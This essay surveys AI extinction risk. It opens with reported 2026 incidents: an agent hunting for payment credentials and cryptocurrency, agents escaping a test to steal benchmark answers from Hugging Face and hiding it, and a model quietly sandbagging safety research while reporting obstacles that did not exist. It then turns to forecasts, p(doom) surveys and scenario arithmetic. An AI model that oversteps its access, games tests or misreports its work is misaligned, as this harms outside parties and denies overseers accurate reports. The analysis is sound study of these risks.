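Mythos 5 also pursued a small instrumental goal during the run in which it published the malicious package. The model needed an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. Nobody had told it to look for money, but Anthropic found that it tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free alternative. In the UK test, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into an account that another AI agent had created, as Thubron describes in *Anthropic AI went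 rogue during a cyber test*.

These cases fit the argument that resources help with almost any goal, but they also fit Gallow's objection to it. Mythos 5 looked for money because one step of its task required some, and moved on when it could do without it. An AI that gathered resources in case they proved useful later would be much closer to the takeover stories. The OpenAI agents came closer to doing this when they sought better internet infrastructure, partly for general use.

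### Holding back on safety research

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when they used it for safety research. One researcher made no progress for days on a study of sabotage by AI, then progressed quickly after switching to another model. *AI 2027* describes similar behavior about a year later, when Agent-4 sabotages safety research.

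OpenAI published its investigation in November. The researchers took coding tasks and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that each task looked like either safety research or work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and 16% in the capability versions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives further figures from the investigation:

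| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the model's reasoning mentioned hiding its reduced help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Nearly all of the gap was therefore in runs where Astra had expressed some ethical doubt, however brief. This doesn't prove that doubt caused the poor work, but another result supports that explanation. When researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. This is easier to explain if Astra was uneasy about the tasks and reluctant to refuse openly than if it was trying to protect itself. Some of the tasks, such as an experiment in training a model to avoid monitoring, would make many people uneasy. OpenAI says the model may refuse such requests but must tell the user.

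OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release, but it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in Astra's written reasoning. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during one stage of training. One automated grader used in training somewhat favored quietly reduced help over a refusal or a full answer, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the gap.

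Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects reactions to the findings. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, called them "terrifying if true", and Soares thought they showed that developers don't understand what happens inside their models. Marcus Williams, who presented OpenAI's simpler explanation, still warned that the behaviour could slow safety research more than other work, whatever its cause. A researcher might also abandon a good safety method because the model had quietly tested it poorly.

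In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to help less without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of capability-related ones. The true rates could be higher, because the reasoning often didn't mention such a decision. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier AISI study of four other models by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models often refused openly, which researchers can at least see.

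### What the cases leave out

The longest attack of 2026 came from OpenAI's agents. In July they escaped a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Thubron reports that the attack lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the agents also tried to hide what they had done.

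| Case | What it supports | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Ability to break into a well-protected network | Motive, persistence, coordination, physical control, success against active defenders |
| Mythos 5 and the open-source project | Willingness to deceive outsiders, and some coordination | Physical control, persistence after discovery, success against alert defenders |
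| Mythos 5's malicious package | Willingness to cause harm, and success against unsuspecting targets | Coordination, physical control, persistence after discovery |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Escape from a test, and days of activity against real companies | Physical control, survival after discovery |
| Astra's underperformance | Weaker human oversight | Persistence, coordination, physical control, success against defenders |

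The agents kept trying, sometimes for days, but an AI attempting a takeover would also have to survive people's efforts to stop it. In the UK incident, AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering the activity. But the activity had begun up to three days earlier, and AISI noticed it through general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the test itself.

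In the UK test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. This bears on Lee's disagreement with *AI 2027* about whether many copies of an AI would check one another or act together. These agents helped one another without being asked, but they all had the same assignment, so their cooperation isn't evidence of a shared hidden goal.

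The nearest evidence on physical control comes from a simulation. The later version of Mythos Preview that beat The Last Ones six times also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. An AI that could do the same to a real plant might cause a serious accident. RAND's team thought an extinction attempt would require running power stations and factories without people, which is a different and much harder problem.

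Agents have done best against people who weren't expecting them. The malicious package reached 15 systems and the break-in at Hugging Face succeeded, but the attack on the open-source project failed once one student looked at it closely.

These gaps suggest a test for the scenario in which AI seizes the internet, the opening of one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories. If this were starting to happen, agents would keep running after their operators cut them off, pay for their own computers, and regain access to systems after defenders removed them. An agent that only finds a new way into a network would show a capability that Zero Energy has already measured.

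### Early signs or flawed tests

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasizes human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AI systems have long achieved goals through shortcuts their designers didn't intend. In these tests, people built agents to exploit software and put them in flawed or deliberately permissive settings. Mitchell is more worried about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm.

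Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thinks the incidents deserve to be taken extremely seriously. Companies have billions of dollars at stake in stopping their models from behaving this way, and they still can't. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot have all disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by their agents, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one company's training. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* points out that Anthropic's written principles for Claude say it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Claude's assignment to hack a simulated network didn't require it to deceive a real developer.

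Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models on the same challenge took none, which suggests that test design is not a complete explanation. The difference is also evidence against the idea that any capable AI will behave this way, and it suggests that training matters a lot. Mitchell's reading fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since a clearer statement of what it was allowed to attack would probably have prevented much of the trouble. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because telling it that the target was a real outsider made no difference in AISI's replays.

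On either reading, the agents didn't need an agenda of their own to attack real people. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence that an AI would cause harm while pursuing a task than that it would follow a long-term plan to take power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, and AISI concluded that Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project to solve the challenge it had been given.

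### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Someone who had just read about Mythos 5 might easily have taken these events for the start of a takeover. Engadget describes people wondering whether attacks by AI, or even rogue AI, were the common cause of recent hacks and outages.

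The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that its outage didn't stem from AI. But AI was indirectly linked to the outages, because organisations were rushing to fix flaws that it had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such repairs.

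A failed update and a successful attack can look the same to someone who can't log in. Several failures in one week also seem more meaningful than they are, because people forget the weeks when failures were spread out. Some disruption does involve AI. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack that put some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days. But if people directed that attack, it was a crime committed with a better tool, and it is little evidence of whether AI would act against everyone's wishes.

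A false story about an AI that hides its work is harder to correct, because a believer can treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the AI hid it. In the Mythos 5 incident, AISI had transcripts of the agent's runs and could check what it had done and when.

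## Expert surveys, forecasts and personal probabilities

The hacking incidents of 2026 helped bring a specialist argument about the odds of extinction to the public. In a resignation post on 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

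Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed the warning that AI could kill everyone, putting the chance at more than 10% within a decade. NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end* also quotes Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models is low. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, so the estimate mostly concerns systems that nobody has built.

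Some writers then merged the two warnings. Coxon's date was the end of the decade and Hubinger's was ten years away, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and The Irish Times both attached the 10% to 2030, about six years earlier than Hubinger's date. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains that this matters because a date adds the claim that by then someone will have built and deployed the dangerous systems and they will have got past every safeguard.

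Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents, examples or proposals that regulators could act on. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Coxon admitted needing to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity. Because there was no scenario to examine, the percentage became the most concrete part of the story. But Forlini saw some value in the warning, because Coxon had given up Anthropic shares and might make it easier for colleagues to speak.

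### What goes into a 10%

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". According to Axios, even the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is making a wild guess.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear something more like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

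The same 10% can also come from different beliefs. One person might be almost sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but think it has only a 10% chance of arriving within the forecast period. Another might expect it to arrive, and give equal weight to a theory that puts the danger at 20% and one that puts it near zero. A sudden slowdown in AI research would reassure the first person much more than the second.

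*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of p(doom) that range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Holden Karnofsky at 50%. The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Evan Hubinger's figure is for extinction within a decade, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited a p(doom) of 15% as a sign of techno-optimism, which bewildered experts.

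### Experts against superforecasters

The most elaborate attempt to do better than individual guesses was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes one group of 89 experts in AI, nuclear war and other relevant fields, and another of 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

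The participants made forecasts, then spent months trying to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. These were the estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
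| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. Experts on existential risk in general gave the highest median, 4.75%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, which would be surprising if either side had strong evidence that the other hadn't seen.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to humanity over the next century, and tried to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces many of their disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on nuclear risk, offers one guess about where such differences come from. He told CNN, in an interview carried by Scripps News, that there is something "very seductive" about programming a computer and seeing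 it spring to life, and that people who have had this experience find it easier to imagine limitless progress. That may explain some of the concern, but it doesn't show whether the concern is justified.

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but people still quoted the 0.38% figure in the debate of September 2026. The Irish Times quoted it alongside a 2023 estimate by nine other forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe. The second number is 80 times as large, but it covers the death of most of humanity by 2200, so the two groups weren't forecasting the same event.

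### Thousands of AI researchers and three questions

The largest survey has a similar problem with definitions. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gave participants one of three similar questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What the researchers had to estimate | Median | Mean |
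|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its probability can't be higher than the first's, but the answers to it were higher. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, and because people like round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, and critics of *AI 2027* say a vivid story has the same effect.

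The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A journalist could accurately report that the median estimate is 5%, that the mean is 16%, or that about half of the researchers say 10% or more. All of these figures cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

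Who answers the question affects the result even more than how it is worded. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a version of the first question, and their mean answer was 50.5% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They had chosen to come, and the question asked them to suppose that AI development was "unimpeded", so their answers aren't comparable with those of a broad sample of researchers. But AI researchers also chose their field, often because they believed AI could change the world, and those who answer a survey about its dangers may differ from those who ignore it.

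AI researchers may not be the right experts to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them know machine learning well but have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that AI insiders who worry about extinction tend to know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. Someone estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic, for example, needs to understand laboratories and epidemics as well as AI.

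AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in 2016, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and 2% in 2019, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). By 2023 it was back at 5% on two of the three wordings of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. If researchers based their estimates of the danger on a detailed model of AI progress, one might expect a 14-year change to affect them more. However, the questions weren't identical, and a person could reasonably believe that the danger is the same whenever the technology arrives.

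### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its 339 experts, and the institute also questions superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That would be more than 800 million deaths, but still far short of extinction.

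Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for two possible worlds. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. With rapid progress, it can by then match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
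| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way is an improvement because it separates how fast AI will improve from how dangerous it would be. Suppose two people accept both figures for 2100 and ignore any intermediate rate of progress. If one thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and the other 75%, their overall estimates will be 4% and 8%. The difference comes entirely from their disagreement about the speed of progress, which they could largely settle by waiting until 2030.

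In their written explanations, panel members also disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before a larger one could happen. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Most forecasters therefore expect some sort of warning. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts on this question, although its threshold of 50 deaths is far below extinction.

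Other recent figures are much higher. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. The most likely explanation is that the two panels meant very different things by "catastrophe".

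### Three possible foundations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not be guided by any of these numbers. They published the essay in 2024 and reissued it during the 2026 debate. They think a forecaster could convince a sceptic only with past frequencies, a reliable model or a good track record.

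Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class, have had accidents. People have proposed reference classes for extinction by AI, including the extinctions of other animals and the industrial revolution, but these give no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. The record of harm from AI so far isn't much help either. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that extending a trend in deaths from AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would only be a forecast about today's technology.

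A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts nobody has seen, and use physics to estimate how large one would have to be to end global agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent relationship for AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament forecasters' written explanations, they found the same kinds of stories that other people tell, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster and kills everyone by accident.

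That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then interpret as vague fears again. They don't accuse anyone of lying or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan even advises the institute's panel.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Worried people are more likely to join the AI safety and forecasting communities, where a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving a zero chance to something that then happens is unlimited, so it's safer to aim high. A forecaster who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible will do best by reporting the average, about 5%, which others may mistake for a settled view. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also biases in the other direction, but set them aside because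 they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI.

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction methods, takes a similar view. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that predictions of extinction look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", since they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to that outcome. This description fits the later steps of an extinction scenario better than the early ones, which can include testable predictions, such as that AI will automate AI research by 2028.

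The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and are influenced by what we want to happen. Véliz thinks the estimates vary so widely "because we are clueless", but also suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with being clueless. Véliz also makes what seems a stronger objection, that people create the future through their actions and, if frightened, may hand power to whoever promises to keep them safe.

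A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI risk with asteroid risk. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, because asteroids arrive without our help, and we shouldn't ignore an approaching one just because we would probably deflect it. AI risk has no such baseline, because AI wouldn't exist without human action, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. So two people may both say 10% when one assumes a strict international treaty and the other assumes that nobody does anything. Most people who quote a p(doom) don't say what they are assuming.

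### What a good track record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events to which they give a 10% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but extinction can happen at most once. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by September 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives to that date, the first will have assigned 90% to what happened and the second 99%, which favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. Survival would count heavily against someone who had said 95%, but only if they had also given a date.

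Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions wouldn't reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never reports less than 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions covering every level of probability, it could take around a hundred million forecasts from each to show which is better.

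The number is that large partly because of how the comparison is set up. Roughly a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and every event had a true probability below 1%. Someone who gave a 1% chance to things that practically never happen would be detected even sooner, because if those forecasts were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event occurring in 300 forecasts. Better tests could therefore detect a general habit of exaggeration. The more serious difficulty is that they still couldn't show that a person who is good at judging the risk of coups and epidemics is also good at judging the risk of superintelligence.

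The 2022 tournament has already provided some evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. On four measures of AI progress, the forecasters had given these chances to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
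| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This probably matters for how much to trust their 0.38% estimate, since the 2026 panel's estimates rise fivefold or more if progress is rapid. But the four misses aren't independent, because one wrong belief about the pace of AI would produce them all. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate change in every field.

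The institute had hoped to find out whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction, but it found no correlation. So we have no way to choose between the groups, at least until many more of the questions have answers in 2030.

The results do support combining forecasts, which Shendruk dismisses as turning many baseless numbers into one. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, although it didn't beat a simple extension of past trends. Taking a median helps when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but it doesn't remove a wrong assumption about superintelligence that everyone shares.

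Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 both groups raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. Their forecasts may still be too cautious. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability, but METR measured a model at just over three hours in May, while the survey was still open.

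AI models probably now forecast short-run questions as well as superforecasters do, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This may make forecasts of elections and economic data cheaper, but an AI's p(doom) would have no more foundation than a person's.

### Why people use the numbers anyway

Defenders of p(doom) treat a probability as the strength of someone's belief, which changes as evidence comes in. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding this Bayesian reasoning. It allows even a unique event to have a probability, though there are no similar cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept that, but they object to governments acting on beliefs that nobody can justify to the people the resulting policies would burden.

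In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. He still agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, because if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the risk is 2% or 20%, but it does depend on the size of the reduction, which is also a guess.

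A decision about a safety measure implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction and cost as much as society normally spends to save 100,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, it is worth the money if the risk is above about 1 in 40,000. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Stating the number at least lets other people challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts of AI progress make it possible to see who is consistently right.

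Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of calculation as the main danger. When billions of lives are at stake, even a tiny and unsupported probability can seem to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. The example also assumes that the measure works, but they think restricting AI would probably increase the risk. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

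The wide disagreement among people who were paid to debate whether AI could cause extinction is good evidence that the question is open. If there were a simple proof that it couldn't, or that it certainly would, their estimates would probably have moved closer together over months of argument. The disagreement isn't evidence that the answer lies somewhere in the middle of their estimates, because people can disagree for centuries about things for which none of them has any evidence.

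Davila Montenegro argues that a believable mechanism for severe harm can justify precautions before anyone has a precise probability, provided that people also test whether the precautions work. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including negligible ones. Independent testing of powerful models might well meet both standards. The probability matters much more for a long ban on building more capable AI, which would be hard to justify if the risk were one in a million and easy to justify if it were one in ten.

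## How to assess a scenario that has no numerical model

Each detail that a writer adds to a takeover scenario can make it more convincing, but also makes it less likely to come true as written. By the conjunction rule of probability, the chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. For example, an AI can't be more likely to escape and hide in a Norwegian data centre than to escape.

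### Why detail persuades

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people break this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

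Tversky and Kahneman also tried this on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

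Critics of the Linda experiment have suggested that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That can't explain the forecasters' answers, because neither group saw the other's question.

People seem to judge probabilities better when they think in counts rather than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When people were asked instead for the number of men out of 100, only about 25% made this mistake. Someone assessing a takeover scenario can similarly imagine 100 futures that have reached a certain step and ask how many go on to the next.

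### Long chains and many routes

The chance of a whole scenario is the chance of its first step, multiplied by the chance of the second step if the first has happened, and so on. A scenario with many steps can therefore be unlikely even if each step is likely. But people can also underestimate the chance of an outcome if they overlook that earlier steps make later ones more likely, or that other routes lead to the same outcome.

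| What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| Five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened | 33% |
| Five steps, each 50% likely once the earlier ones have happened | 3% |
| Five steps that each look 50% likely, but all depend on how fast AI improves | 30% |
| At least one of ten independent paths, each 3% likely | 26% |
| At least one of ten paths, each 3% likely, that all require a misaligned AI | 10% |

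The third row assumes that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that each step has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance. All five steps happen 59% of the time if progress is fast and almost never if it is slow, for an average of about 30%. That is roughly ten times the result of multiplying the five 50% chances together. Davila Montenegro also warns about multiplying guessed probabilities when the uncertainties may be linked.

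The last row assumes a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned, and a 30% chance for each path if it is. Each path still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten occurs can't exceed 10%, which limits how much Yudkowsky and Soares can strengthen their argument by pointing to many paths.

The same arithmetic can make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs five safeguards to work and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five work is only 33%. That figure matters only if humanity really needs all five. Listing only what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen tends to produce a low estimate of its probability, while listing only what must go right to prevent one tends to produce a high estimate.

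### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a chain of premises like this one. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build affordable AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
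| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until roughly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the result, about 5%, in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The note about the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises Carlsmith now considered more likely. Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", but thinks they communicate a view better than a phrase such as "significant risk".

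The overall probability is very sensitive to modest disagreements about the premises. Someone who gave the six premises 80%, 90%, 60%, 75%, 60% and 95% would get 18%. Someone who gave them 50%, 70%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 90% would get 0.6%, about thirty times less, without considering any premise close to impossible.

The reasons behind Carlsmith's 40% estimate can be more informative than the number, and a reader can examine them without deciding whether the number is right. Carlsmith doubts that AI systems seeking power would always succeed, partly because people react to accidents. After a serious failure, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and countries might agree to ban certain systems. People have held back on other technologies, including nuclear power after well-known accidents and human cloning for ethical reasons. But these responses might come too late if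 AI improved very quickly, or if dangerous systems behaved well until they were strong enough to resist.

Yudkowsky calls the general method the "multiple-stage fallacy" and thinks it produces answers that are too low. His best-known example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% each, the chance of surviving all six was about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

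One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky's explanation of how such estimates go wrong is persuasive. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than forecasters first thought, so 50% is too low for the fifth. People find it hard to imagine in advance how much those four results would change their minds. They are also reluctant to give any stage 98% or 99%, so multiplying the probabilities of enough stages produces a very low total. The list may also leave out routes that skip a stage.

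Yudkowsky has criticised Carlsmith's 80% estimate for strong incentives as absurdly low. The premise is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only systems with a particular combination of abilities. Raising the estimate to 100% would also increase the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The objection is much stronger if the estimates for several premises are too low for the same reason.

Carlsmith anticipated the problem and added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. But leaving the argument undivided can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. We also can't work out from Yudkowsky's objection how far to raise an estimate. Someone who used it to dismiss every low number couldn't recognise a scenario that really was improbable.

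There is more than one reasonable way to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its list of claims to Carlsmith's premises but also includes the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Estimating the overall probability from two such lists would be worthwhile, because if the results differ greatly for the same event, at least one set of guesses is wrong.

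### Separating the storytellers from the insurers

Carpenter and colleagues propose a process they call "dark speculation", in which one group writes scenarios and a separate group quantifies them. They separate the two tasks because the person who invents a frightening story may not be the best judge of how likely it is.

The idea comes from the American Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one example, a car bomb explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. It contains 100 pounds of TNT and enough radioactive caesium to contaminate an area stretching about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

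For AI, an agency would write an equally specific story. Carpenter and colleagues sketch one in which a terrorist makes a nerve agent with the help of an AI that designs molecules, then leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer should accept and at what price, would estimate how often something like this might happen and how much harm it would do. The agency would add their estimate to its running total, publish the total and the story, and then start on another story.

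The central formula is simple:

expected loss per year = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

Suppose AI accidents of a familiar kind happen once every ten years and cost $1 billion each, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. Now suppose someone imagines a much larger disaster, and underwriters estimate that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion. That adds $500 million a year to the expected loss, so an analyst who counts only past events misses five-sixths of the total. An analyst who has no organised process but happens to think of a fifth of the imagined risk would still miss $400 million a year.

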